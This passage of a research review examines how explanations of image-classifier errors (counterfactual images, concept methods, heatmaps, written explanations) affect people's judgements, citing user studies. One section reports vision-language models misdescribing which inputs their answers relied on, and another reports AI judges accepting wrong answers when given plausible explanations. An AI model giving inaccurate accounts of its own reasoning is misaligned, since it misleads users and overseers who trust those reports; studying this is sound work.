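Nguyen and colleagues also describe a photo of a tow truck that both ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr labelled "cab". Everyone who judged the label without an explanation rejected it. Of six other people who saw similar images, with or without boxes, three accepted it. According to the text, six people judged the label without an explanation, but the figure lists only three, apparently twice. If the explanation had no effect and three of the 12 people would have accepted the label anyway, there is about a 9% chance that all three would be in the explanation group. If only three people saw no explanation, making nine in total, the chance is about 24%.

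The researchers chose the tow truck as an illustration from a study with thousands of test images. They also give a bird photo for which all four people shown plain neighbours accepted a wrong label and all three shown matched patches rejected it. These two examples don't show how often such results occur.

### The smallest change that alters the label

The best-known way to make a counterfactual image comes from Wachter and colleagues and looks for the smallest edit that changes the label. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, give the quantity that the software minimises:

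(*b*ₜ(*I*′) − *p*ₜ)² + λ‖*I* − *I*′‖₁

*I* is the original image and *I*′ the edited one. In the first term, *b*ₜ(*I*′) is the classifier's score for the desired label and *p*ₜ is the target score, so the term shrinks as the two get closer. The second term adds up how much each pixel has changed, which favours edits that leave most pixels alone. The constant λ sets how heavily these changes are penalised.

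Suppose a classifier has labelled a 5 as "3" and gives "5" a score of 0.1. The target is 1 and λ is 0.01.

| Image | Score for "5" | Total pixel change | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A few pixels changed | 0.80 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Digit redrawn clearly | 0.99 | 40 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The small edit has the lowest sum by a wide margin. If λ were 1, its sum would be 2.04 and the unedited image would have the lowest sum, so the software would have no counterfactual to show. In practice, the software starts from the original image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that lowers the sum.

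Neither term rewards a change that a person can see or name. Edits too faint for people to notice can change a neural network's label, so a reader may see two pictures that look identical but have different labels. The reader can conclude that the label was easy to change, but doesn't learn why the classifier labeled the 5 as a 3.

### How people correct a misclassified image

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactual images by hand. Forty-two computer science students edited 50 misclassified digits with a simple drawing tool that showed the right and wrong labels. Their task was to help the program label each image correctly, and half of them were told to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five more students edited 30 misclassified doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas.

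The students made much larger changes than the minimum-edit method and two related algorithms. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but their edits were still larger than those of the three algorithms. A fourth algorithm, Revise, which redraws the image with a generative model, made changes about as large as the students'. To measure the classifier's confidence in each edited digit, Delaney and colleagues ran it many times with random parts of the network switched off. The average score was 0.94 for the students' versions, 0.59 to 0.66 for the three small-edit algorithms and 0.33 for Revise.

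People's edits also had recognisable content. When the classifier had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels imperceptibly, except for Revise, which produced nothing. People also completed an unfinished doodle of a pizza. By a measure based on the network's gradients, people's images were closer than any algorithm's to typical members of the correct class.

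Part of that closeness may come from averaging. For each image, the researchers averaged all the participants' versions into one picture before comparing it with the algorithms' output. This removes individual quirks, so the result tends to look more typical than a single person's drawing. But averaging doesn't easily explain the rotor blades, and it can't have exaggerated the size of people's edits.

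Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble a typical member of the other class, but they inferred this from how people drew such images. Nobody in the study chose between a small edit and a large one. The task also favoured large edits, because a student can't know exactly where a network's boundary between "3" and "5" lies, and drawing an unmistakable 5 is a sensible way to make sure of crossing it.

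Researchers also have not tested whether images like these would help anyone understand an error. A complete helicopter is easy to recognise, but it may mostly remind the reader what helicopters look like. If one short stroke would have changed the classifier's answer, the full set of rotor blades hides how little was missing. People's edits also reflect their own theory of the mistake, which may have little to do with why the classifier made it.

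### Tests of what people learn from contrasting images

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) came closer to testing understanding, though they used other people's drawings instead of edited ones. According to Delaney and colleagues, 1,150 participants drew common objects, such as an avocado, for a classifier to identify. Some then saw other drawings of the same object, and others saw similar drawings from different classes, such as a pear or a potato. The explanations made a difference only when the classifier had failed to recognise the drawing. In those cases, seeing drawings of the same object raised people's ratings of how well they understood the system and of what it could do, but seeing drawings from other classes did not.

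The avocados came from the correct class, unlike the neighbours in the digit studies, which supported the wrong label. A person who sees how others draw avocados can work out what was missing from their own drawing. Cai and colleagues thought the contrasting drawings might have surprised people. Delaney and colleagues add that people could see examples from up to three other classes at once, which may have confused them. The ratings measure perceived understanding and don't show whether anyone could predict the next failure.

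Other tests of counterfactual explanations for images have been too small to be conclusive. In an experiment by Goyal and colleagues with 26 people, accuracy was 77.8% when highlighting showed the regions that distinguished two classes, 74.3% with ordinary highlighting and 71.1% with no explanation. None of the differences was statistically significant. Akula and colleagues reported large benefits, but their study had 20 experts, with only two in each of its ten conditions.

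### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

Recent methods use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, to keep the edits visible and realistic. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that changing one meaningful feature decisively is easier to understand than making the smallest possible change. Their method searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier, which makes the search less likely to exploit a local quirk. It also restores the parts of the photo that don't need to change and prevents each new counterfactual from repeating an earlier one. For a classifier that detected blond hair, one counterfactual changed the hair colour, and another changed how masculine or feminine the face looked, exposing a bias that a single image could have missed.

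Bender and colleagues tested how useful these images were with a simulated user, a program that knew which features ought to matter and proposed corrections to the training data. In one test, the classifier had learned to associate smiles with a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. Retraining it on the corrected data removed 70% of its errors, compared with 38% for the best competing method. This shows that the images contained the information needed to repair the fault. But a program that already knows the right features can't misread a counterfactual, so the test provides little evidence about how people would interpret the images.

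In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) also used software to measure how often the edit changed the label, how much it altered the pixels, and whether face recognition still identified the same person. Neither set of experiments can show whether people understand an error better after seeing such an image.

Realistic edits also create a new way to misread an explanation. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photos of women, a combination that is rare in their training data. An older diffusion method changed the label in 75% of cases, often by adding unconvincing facial hair. Their own method changed it in only 1.3% and left the rest of the face mostly unchanged. When asked to make a woman look male, it kept her long hair but removed her make-up, following correlations in the data. A reader may conclude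 that the classifier relies on make-up, when the diffusion model may have removed it only because make-up and female faces usually appear together in its training photos.

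## Explaining an error in words or named parts

ResNet-50 labelled a photo of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heatmap of this photo marks some regions, but the reader has to guess what they have to do with shovels. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) traces the label to two things that often appear in photos of shovels: dirt, and the ski pants people wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The network had apparently not been trained on images of an astronaut's trousers and treated them as ski pants. Fel's thesis presents CRAFT as a way to show what the evidence is as well as where it is in the image.

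### How CRAFT finds concepts

A concept, in this sense, is a pattern in a network's internal values that recurs across many photos. CRAFT looks for the concepts behind one label at a time. The software collects photos to which the classifier gave that label, rightly or wrongly, and cuts them into smaller crops. It runs each crop through part of the network, which turns it into a list of features. Then it searches for a few patterns that, added together in different amounts, come close to reproducing every list:

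*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ

Each row of *A* holds the features of one crop, each column of *W* holds one concept, and *U* holds the amount of each concept in each crop. None of these numbers can be negative, so concepts can't cancel each other out. If one concept has the pattern (2, 1, 0) and another has (0, 1, 2), a crop with the features (4, 3, 2) contains two units of the first and one of the second.

To measure how much a concept matters, the software turns all the concepts down by random amounts and records how the label's score varies. The concept's importance is the share of this variation that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. Suppose that removing dirt lowers the score by 3 points, removing ski pants lowers it by 1, and the two effects add up. Variation is proportional to the square of the effect, so the importance is 0.9 for dirt and 0.1 for ski pants. A reader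 could easily take 0.9 to mean that dirt supplied 90% of the evidence, when it supplied 75%.

A person, not the software, names each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it and deciding that they show, for example, dirt. This leaves room for belief projection. Fel and colleagues tested how clear the crops are by showing people five at a time, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class. Lay people found the odd one out 61% of the time and machine-learning experts 70%, compared with 20% by guessing. When the researchers used an earlier layer of the network to split concepts into narrower ones, the figures rose to 67% and 75%, though the experts' gain could be due to chance. Most people could see what the crops had in common, but a label such as "ski pants" is still one person's interpretation.

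### Concepts and the two foxes

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with the three scenarios that Colin and colleagues had used to test heatmaps. The table shows the average share of the classifier's labels that people predicted correctly. The first two rows come from the earlier experiment.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
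| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT was better than any heatmap at revealing that a classifier relied on the background. It didn't help with the foxes, which ResNet-50 often confuses. The Utility ratio, which compares people's accuracy with and without an explanation, was 1.53 for the huskies and wolves, 1.15 for the leaves and 0.87 for the foxes. Fel and colleagues conclude that no method yet improves on having no explanation in the fox scenario. It is less certain that CRAFT made people less accurate, because the groups took part in different experiments.

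So knowing what the classifier responded to was not enough to anticipate this confusion. One likely reason is that CRAFT explains each label separately, and kit foxes and red foxes have the same parts. A reader can learn from a concept that shows ears that ears count towards "kit fox", but ears probably count towards "red fox" too. In the worked example of the two white dogs, the breeds differed only in how much weight the classifier gave the same features, so an accurate list of concepts would not have explained that error either.

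### Predicting a classifier from a scorecard

A scorecard does give the weights. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, explain a vision transformer's decision about one label, such as whether a photo shows a school bus, with a short list of parts and points. Software sorts small patches of many photos into groups by their features and keeps the groups that best predict the classifier's decisions. It then fits a rule:

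"yes" if Σ *p*ₖ · [*a*ₖ > *m*ₖ] ≥ *T*

Here *a*ₖ is the share of the photo that group *k* covers, and *m*ₖ is the share it must cover to earn points. The bracket is 1 if the group covers enough and 0 if it doesn't, *p*ₖ is the group's points, and *T* is the total needed for a "yes". On the school bus card, wheels and dark glass earn 2 points each, so together they fall short of the 5 needed. Parts more specific to school buses, such as yellow panels, earn 4. One school bus scored 14, and an ambulance scored 2 for its wheels.

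The card imitates the classifier from outside, so the two can disagree. Across 20 randomly chosen classes, they agreed 98.4% of the time when "yes" and "no" decisions counted equally, but most of the "no" photos were easy. When the classifier rejected photos from the five most similar classes, the card agreed only 62% of the time, and only 16% of the time for beagles. The cards therefore match the classifier least well on look-alikes, where readers most need an explanation.

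In the user study, 30 volunteers studied the cards for three labels (prairie chicken, beagle and school bus), each with six solved examples. They then predicted the classifier's answer for eight new photos per label. The cards identified the parts by colour, and the researchers never named the object. Participants were right 60.4% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and applying the cards perfectly would have been right 87.5% of the time.

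| Type of photo (number) | Classifier's answer | Participants who said "yes" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target object (9) | Yes | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Look-alike that the classifier wrongly accepted (3) | Yes | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Look-alike that only the card accepted (3) | No | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Look-alike that neither accepted (6) | No | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Other object of the same kind (3) | No | 54.4% | 45.6% |

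The second row covers the classifier's errors. A general lean towards "yes" could explain its 63.3%, because participants said "yes" to 64.9% of all the photos. They said "yes" to 54% of the look-alikes that the classifier rejected, 9 points less than for the errors. With only three misclassified photos, that gap is very weak evidence that people could anticipate the errors.

In the third row, where the explanation was unfaithful, participants mostly followed the card and so got the classifier's answer wrong. Their confidence was not clearly related to their accuracy. Tredowicz and colleagues had no group that studied the examples without a card, so participants may have learned what they did from the examples alone.

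### Parts that can't borrow evidence

In vision transformers, an explanation that divides an object into parts may also credit one part with evidence from elsewhere in the photo. These networks repeatedly mix information between all the patches of a photo, so the features at a bird's wing also reflect its head and the background. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured this leakage by painting over a part with a uniform colour. In five existing part-based classifiers, the painted-over part kept 66% to 86% of the importance the explanation had given it.

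They built a bird classifier that avoids this. It divides the bird into six parts and processes each one without access to the others. It also processes the 15 possible pairs of parts, then adds up the scores for parts and pairs. The explanation shows each part's percentage contribution beside the same part in a training photo of the predicted species. Removing a part changed the prediction much as the explanation implied, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers.

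This makes it a good test of whether more faithful explanations help people. Tomczyk and colleagues asked 33 people to judge explanations from their classifier, from Grad-CAM, and from two other part-based classifiers, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. They used two tasks from HIVE. One was to pick the true species from four explanations, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The other was to judge from a single explanation whether a prediction was right. The third column of figures below is calculated from the published totals.

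| Explanation | Model right: true species picked | Model wrong: true species picked | Model wrong: model's species picked | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated parts | 57.1% | 30.0% | 46% | 59.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 49.0% | 32.0% | 28% | 42.9% |
| ProtoViT | 54.0% | 24.5% | 39% | 56.0% |
| PDiscoFormer | 30.0% | 20.4% | 37% | 76.0% |

Across all photos, people picked the true species 43.4% of the time with isolated parts and 40.4% with Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be chance. When the model was wrong, the two methods differed by one answer out of 50. In the second task, people accepted more wrong predictions with isolated parts than with Grad-CAM.

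Participants in a study by Tomczyk and colleagues tried to identify the true species. Their choices matched the model's most often when they saw isolated parts (51.5% of the time, against 38.4% with Grad-CAM), which the researchers take as a sign that faithful explanations make a model easier to anticipate. But when the model was wrong, a match meant that participants had chosen the same wrong species. This happened in 23 of 50 cases with isolated parts and 14 of 50 with Grad-CAM. An explanation that accurately shows strong evidence for the wrong species may well persuade people that this species is right. The numbers are too small to establish this, and the study had no group without explanations.

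Tomczyk and colleagues also trained a version of their classifier on photos of aircraft, which it divides into twelve parts. This version labelled a Boeing 747-300 as a 747-200, which differs mainly in having a shorter upper deck. Most of the evidence came from the front of the fuselage, where the upper deck is, and only 7% came from the tail. The front of the fuselage is the right place to look, but even a perfectly faithful division into parts doesn't show that the length of the deck matters, so a reader has to know that already.

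### Sentences derived from the classifier

Text is a natural way to fill this gap, because a sentence can mention the length of the deck. But an ordinary image classifier doesn't produce text, so another program has to write the explanation. One approach trains that program on reasons written by people, so its sentences tend to reflect how those people explain things. Another approach looks for phrases that match the classifier's own features.

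Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, take the second approach. Language models first suggest 130 short phrases that might describe the photo or the predicted class. The software then uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture and a phrase match, to find how the classifier's features would have to change for the photo to match a phrase better. Finally, it calculates how quickly such a change would raise the label's raw score:

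influence = ∇*s* · *v*

Here ∇*s* is the gradient of the score with respect to the features, and *v* is the direction of the change, scaled to length 1. For example, with two features and a gradient of (2, 1), a phrase with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has an influence of 2.0. One with the direction (−0.6, 0.8) has an influence of −0.4, so moving in that direction would lower the score. The explanation consists of the phrases with the highest influence.

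One test photo showed a jay that the classifier had labelled "little blue heron". Two earlier methods, which choose phrases by how well they match a picture, produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". Both phrases had a slightly negative influence on the label. The new method produced "wetland habitat", and most of the training photos of little blue herons show wetlands. This suggests that the background caused the error, which a developer could check by testing the classifier on other birds in wetlands.

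Yamauchi and colleagues tested the method on 100 misclassified photos for each of five classifiers, and it scored higher than the earlier methods every time. However, the tests measured influence, which the method also uses to choose its phrases, so a high score was almost guaranteed. The method also can't find a reason that isn't among the 130 phrases.

The explanations were not tested on people, and it isn't obvious how people would read them. The language models suggest phrases for the class the classifier predicted, so even a wrong label gets phrases that suit it. If the classifier labels a jay as a heron, for example, the explanation may include "wetland habitat". A developer who knows the bird is a jay will see that phrase as a sign of a fault, but someone who can't tell the two birds apart may take it as a good reason to believe the bird is a heron.

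### Models that explain their own answers

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can write explanations of their own answers. They generate these explanations the same way they generate any other text, so an explanation does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer.

Statements about which inputs an answer depends on are easy to verify, and Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) checked such statements in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*. In one of their four tasks, ten models named a film's genres from its poster, its plot summary or both. A model given only one of these also had to state what it would answer with both. The researchers then gave it both and compared the answers.

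The typical model changed its answer for 70.1% of the films when it received the missing input. It predicted a change no more than 9.6% of the time on any of the four tasks. Changes were more common than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and no answers changed in the other two. Adding or dropping one genre counted as a change, which partly explains the 70.1%, but the same definition applied to the predictions.

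When given both inputs, the models also misreported which they had used. They attributed 49% of their answers to the plot summary alone, but this was true of only 26%. For 38% of the films, neither input alone led to the same answer, but the models reported this for only 14%.

Some of the error came from the prompt, which told models they could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this hint for two models, the typical predicted rate of change for films rose from 10% to 32%, which was still too low. The study didn't examine explanations of wrong labels in particular. But if a model can be this wrong about whether a picture affected its answer, its account of which detail mattered deserves little trust without a separate check.

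### Judging an answer without seeing the picture

A reader who can see the photo can at least check whether the details in an explanation are there, but blind people who use a vision-language model can't. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *Believing without Seeing* by showing people a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. One question was what time of day a photo showed. The model answered "noon" and cited a clock on a building and shadows from a high sun, but the right answer was "afternoon".

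The researchers tested whether two scores could warn people about explanations like this. The first is visual fidelity. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions and answers them using the picture, and the score is the share of details it confirms. The explanation for "noon" scored 0.50 because the picture did not support some of its details.

The second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. Software hides the answer in the explanation and estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option. For the clock photo, the support was 0.98 for "noon", 0.72 for "afternoon" and close to zero for the rest, so the score was

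0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57

The explanation didn't include the time on the clock, so it fitted "afternoon" nearly as well. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is a clear warning.

For each version of the display, 30 people gave 300 judgements about a balanced set of 100 questions. People who saw the combined score with the explanation accepted wrong answers 15.4 percentage points less often than people who saw only the explanation. They also rejected right answers 5.3 points less often and were 11.1 points more accurate overall. These figures exclude "unsure" answers. Either score alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only about 2 to 4 points.

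Both kinds of mistake became rarer, so the combined score improved people's judgement and didn't just make them more suspicious. It probably helped by giving them new information from GPT-4o's analysis of the picture. People didn't seem to care much what the numbers meant. When He and colleagues gave the same numbers a different name, such as general "AI confidence", the results were nearly identical. An inaccurate score would therefore probably mislead people as readily as an accurate one helps them.

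The study can't show whether explanations made people accept wrong answers, because every participant saw one. The fidelity score would add less for users of an image classifier, who can see the photo. Contrastiveness might be more useful, at least for classes that look alike. A description of thick white fur and dark eyes suits both a kuvasz and a Great Pyrenees, so its contrastiveness score should be about 0.5 if those are the only options. The reader could tell from that score that the explanation gives no reason to prefer either breed.

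### Plausible explanations and AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models' answers, and these judges can accept explanations too readily. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 vision-language models a picture, a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The study had no human judges, so its results are evidence about AI judges only.

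The judges, who could see the picture throughout, rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when given no explanation. A short, ordinary justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, to 29.7%, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8 points. Arguments written to persuade had about the same effect as ordinary justifications. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

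The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3% with ordinary justifications. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, hardly changed on average. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, similar photos of dogs had much the same effect on people, who accepted more right and wrong labels. But people and models may become more accepting for different reasons. Kayser and colleagues' study of chest X-rays is more direct evidence that written explanations can cause overreliance in people.

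Generic explanations that would fit any answer made the AI judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and explanations taken from a different question made them much more likely to. Knowing the correct answer only partly protected the judges from being persuaded. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly by themselves, yet persuasive arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

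In a further test by Cai and colleagues, 12 of the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with an explanation in words, and 50.3% when a red box also marked the object that the wrong answer named. The box showed only where that object was, which had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

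## How to design and test explanations of errors

Different misreadings need different design changes. If a heatmap highlights the same fur for two dog breeds, naming the highlighted part won't distinguish the breeds. If people infer more than a heatmap shows, making it more accurate won't stop them. Researchers have proposed remedies for several of these misreadings but have rarely tested them on people using images that a model misclassified.

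| Design measure | Failure it addresses | Tried on people | With images | On wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap contrasting two labels | Maps for look-alike classes cover the same region | One small, inconclusive study | Yes | Single examples |
| Chatbot that states an explanation's limits | People infer things the explanation doesn't contain | 316 people | No | No |
| Sliders and part names | Too much detail, or unclear what a highlighted spot is | 24 people, mainly opinions | Mock-ups | No |
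| Photo that the reader can edit | No way to check a guess about the cause | 24 people, mainly opinions | Mock-ups | No |
| Quality scores beside a written explanation | Fluent text makes a wrong answer convincing | Yes | Yes, but hidden from participants | Yes |

### Contrastive heatmaps

Elisha and colleagues sort the questions people ask about heatmaps by whether they include an alternative and whether they concern one class or a group of classes. For a photo of a sports car, "Why a sports car?" has no alternative, "Why a sports car and not a convertible?" has one class as the alternative, and "Why a car and not a truck?" compares two groups of classes.

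A contrastive heatmap answers a question that names an alternative. The simplest way to make one is to run Grad-CAM on the difference between two raw scores:

*s* = *s*(sports car) − *s*(convertible)

Elisha and colleagues keep the map's negative values because they mark regions that are evidence for the convertible. To compare the sports car with all nine other cars in the group, they subtract the sum of the other cars' scores, which can make the map misleading. If wheels add 1 point to every car's score, their value on the map is 1 − 9 = −8, as though they were strong evidence against a sports car. Subtracting the average of the other cars' scores would give 0.

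The worked example of the two white dogs, in which the classifier mistook a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, shows that contrasting two classes can change a map very little. The weights for Great Pyrenees exceed those for kuvasz by 0.4 for pale fur and 0.1 for dark spots. The dog's face has 3 units of fur and 2 of spots, so its value in the contrastive map is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.4. After rescaling, this map looks almost the same as the ordinary one.

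CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, makes the contrast differently. It removes whatever the label's gradient has in common with the gradients of the classes that the classifier most often confuses with it:

*g*′ = *g* − ((*g* · *c*) / (*c* · *c*)) *c*

Here *g* is the gradient for the label and *c* is the average gradient for the confused classes. With kuvasz as the only confused class, *g* is (2.0, 1.0) and *c* is (1.6, 0.9). Then *g* · *c* is 4.1 and *c* · *c* is 3.37, which leaves weights of about 0.05 for pale fur and −0.09 for dark spots. CASE multiplies the channels by these weights and sets negative totals to zero.

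| Square | Ordinary map for Great Pyrenees | Difference between the two scores | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (face) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Top right (fur) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Bottom left (fur) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Bottom right (soccer ball) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 |

The two contrastive maps differ completely on the face, though neither is wrong. The difference map shows what made Great Pyrenees score higher than kuvasz, while CASE shows the evidence for Great Pyrenees that remains after discounting evidence that also supports kuvasz. A caption such as "Why Great Pyrenees and not kuvasz?" would fit both maps, so a reader needs to know what the map shows as well as which labels it compares.

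The weights remaining in the CASE map are also only about 5% of the size of the original ones, but rescaling makes the map look as strong as any other. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for this problem and found none in which the remainder was close to zero. But even their loosest cut-off for this was one ten-thousandth of the original size, so a map based on 5% would have passed.

A contrastive map is more useful when the two classes depend on evidence in different places. Suppose the classifier gave pale fur the same weight for both breeds, but gave dark spots a weight of 1.0 for Great Pyrenees and 0.2 for kuvasz. The fur would cancel out, and the difference map would be half as bright on the soccer ball as on the face. The ordinary map for Great Pyrenees would still barely mark the ball. From the difference map, a developer would learn that the ball's spots had helped the classifier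 choose Great Pyrenees over kuvasz.

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses contrast to explain a real error, in which the classifier labelled a cactus wren as a roadrunner. The maps highlight the bird's head for "roadrunner" and the area around its feet for "cactus wren". An ordinary heatmap would show less, but the reader still has to work out what about the head suggested a roadrunner.

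Most of the evidence for contrastive heatmaps comes from computer tests. Elisha and colleagues blacked out the highlighted regions in steps and tracked the gap between the two labels' scores. By this measure, contrastive Grad-CAM did much better than contrastive integrated gradients (22.6 against 13.5 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet). But they did not test ordinary Grad-CAM the same way, so the result doesn't show that the contrast itself helped. Goyal and colleagues ran the one small study with people and found no significant gain from highlighting the regions that distinguish two classes.

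Designers also have to choose which label to compare with the classifier's prediction. A developer who knows the right label can ask why the classifier didn't predict it. A user doesn't know the right label, so the software has to pick a likely alternative, such as the label with the second-highest score. If neither label is right, comparing them may mislead the user into thinking that one of them must be.

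### Stating what an explanation can't answer

A contrastive map may still lead people to conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator to help people recognise the limits of such leaky explanations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question, using notes the researchers wrote on what each explanation is for, how software makes it and what it can't show.
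3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot's reply states this and gives the reason.
4. The chatbot adds a different explanation that does contain the answer. Ordinary software computes it from the credit model, so the language model doesn't have to supply the numbers.

For example, suppose a user is looking at curves that show how a credit score would change and asks which fact mattered most. The chatbot explains why the curves can't show this, then displays the list of contributions.

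Xuan and colleagues tested this on 316 people. About half saw lists of contributions and the rest saw curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation, another had a chatbot that stated limits but offered no other explanation, and a third had the full chatbot. The chatbot groups practised on two applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each.

Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to only four, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

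| | List: unanswerable questions recognised | List: answerable questions right | Curves: unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 67.6% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states limits | 49.7% | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states limits and adds an explanation | 65.7% | 80.4% | 60.6% |

People recognised more of the unanswerable questions and also got more of the answerable questions right. Greater caution alone would have lowered their accuracy on the answerable ones. With the curves, too, the full version raised accuracy on answerable questions, by 13.4 percentage points. But people who had used the full version still gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

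The chatbot groups also spent five or six minutes longer on the study, so some of their gain may come from extra practice. Practice doesn't easily explain the advantage of the full version over the limited one, because people spent about as long with each. No group received a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that a second explanation alone isn't enough comes from the earlier interviews with nine people.

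The study used credit data and didn't test whether people noticed wrong predictions. An image version would have to handle questions such as "Would the label change if the snow were gone?" A heatmap can't show this, but software could test it by replacing the snow and running the classifier again. Users will also ask whether the label is right. There may be no complementary explanation for that question, because the answer depends on what is in the photo as well as what the classifier did.

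### Sliders, part names and editable photos

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to try mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. The explanations were heatmaps, lists of concepts and prototypes (matching patches from other photos). Each type came in a fixed version and three interactive ones. Participants had about two minutes to study each explanation and were asked to name the most and least important parts of the bird according to the explanation.

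One interactive version had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation. Twelve participants said this made the explanations less overwhelming. In another version, pointing at a heatmap showed the name of the nearest part of the bird. Eighteen participants liked this, and they rated it above every other version for making it easy to link regions to parts. Naming the parts only partly fixes a weakness of heatmaps, because the name "wing" doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the wing's colour, its shape or the branch behind it.

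The third version let people edit the photo. Six menus each offered the original appearance of a part and one alternative, such as a red or a blue wing, and the explanation and the predicted species changed to match. Twenty participants found this useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Six used it to correct their reading of the concept list, in which crossed-out concepts were absent from the photo.

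Twelve participants found the edits overwhelming, and 11 couldn't separate the effects of several changes made at once. Six menus with two options each allow 64 versions of the photo. In 61 of 72 trials, people dealt with this by making one change at a time and undoing it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest building this limit into the design, which would leave only six altered photos to compare with the original. They also recommend a fixed default view that makes sense without any interaction.

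These results are mostly opinions. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. All participants had an academic or research affiliation, and the study did not test whether they could detect a wrong species. The menus also changed only parts of the bird. Editing the background would be a more direct way to investigate a background error, because if the label stays the same after the snow is removed, it can't depend on the snow alone. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that people may keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe.

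### When to show only a score, or nothing

Someone deciding whether to accept a single label may be better off without a heatmap. Heatmaps rarely help with classes that look alike, and in the chest X-ray study, adding them to the model's confidence score barely improved error detection. A confidence score alone is therefore a sensible default for these classes, provided the developers have checked that the scores match accuracy on the kind of images users will submit.

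An explanation that mainly makes people more suspicious may also do more harm than good. In Yang and colleagues' prediction task, explanations would have improved people's overall accuracy only if the classifier was wrong on more than about 36% of the photos. Added suspicion can still be worthwhile where missing an error would be very harmful. A written warning would be an easier way to raise suspicion, but in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study, a warning without heatmaps did not change people's median rating of a faulty classifier.

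Heatmaps make more sense for a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the background and can look at many photos. Users can benefit from an explanation they can check against the photo, such as a list of the ingredients an AI has recognised in a meal.

The timing of the advice may also matter. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. But the radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study also judged each X-ray before seeing any AI feedback, and they still became less accurate after the feedback when the AI was wrong.

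### A protocol for testing explanations

Suppose a company runs a test to decide whether to add heatmaps to an app that identifies birds. Users of the app see a species name and decide whether to believe it, so participants in the test should do the same. Asking participants to predict the classifier's label instead would force them to study the heatmaps, which users of the app can ignore.

Two experiments by Buçinca and colleagues show that the choice of task can change which explanations people trust and prefer. In one, 183 people predicted what a simulated AI would decide about the fat content of meals, and they trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In the other, people made the decision themselves with the AI's advice. They trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but recognised the AI's errors better when shown similar meals.

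Preferences in the prediction task happened to favour the explanation that was better for catching errors, but a designer who relied on preferences from the realistic task would have chosen the worse one. This reversal may not come entirely from whose decision it was, because the tasks differed in other ways too. For example, people in the prediction task saw the true fat content.

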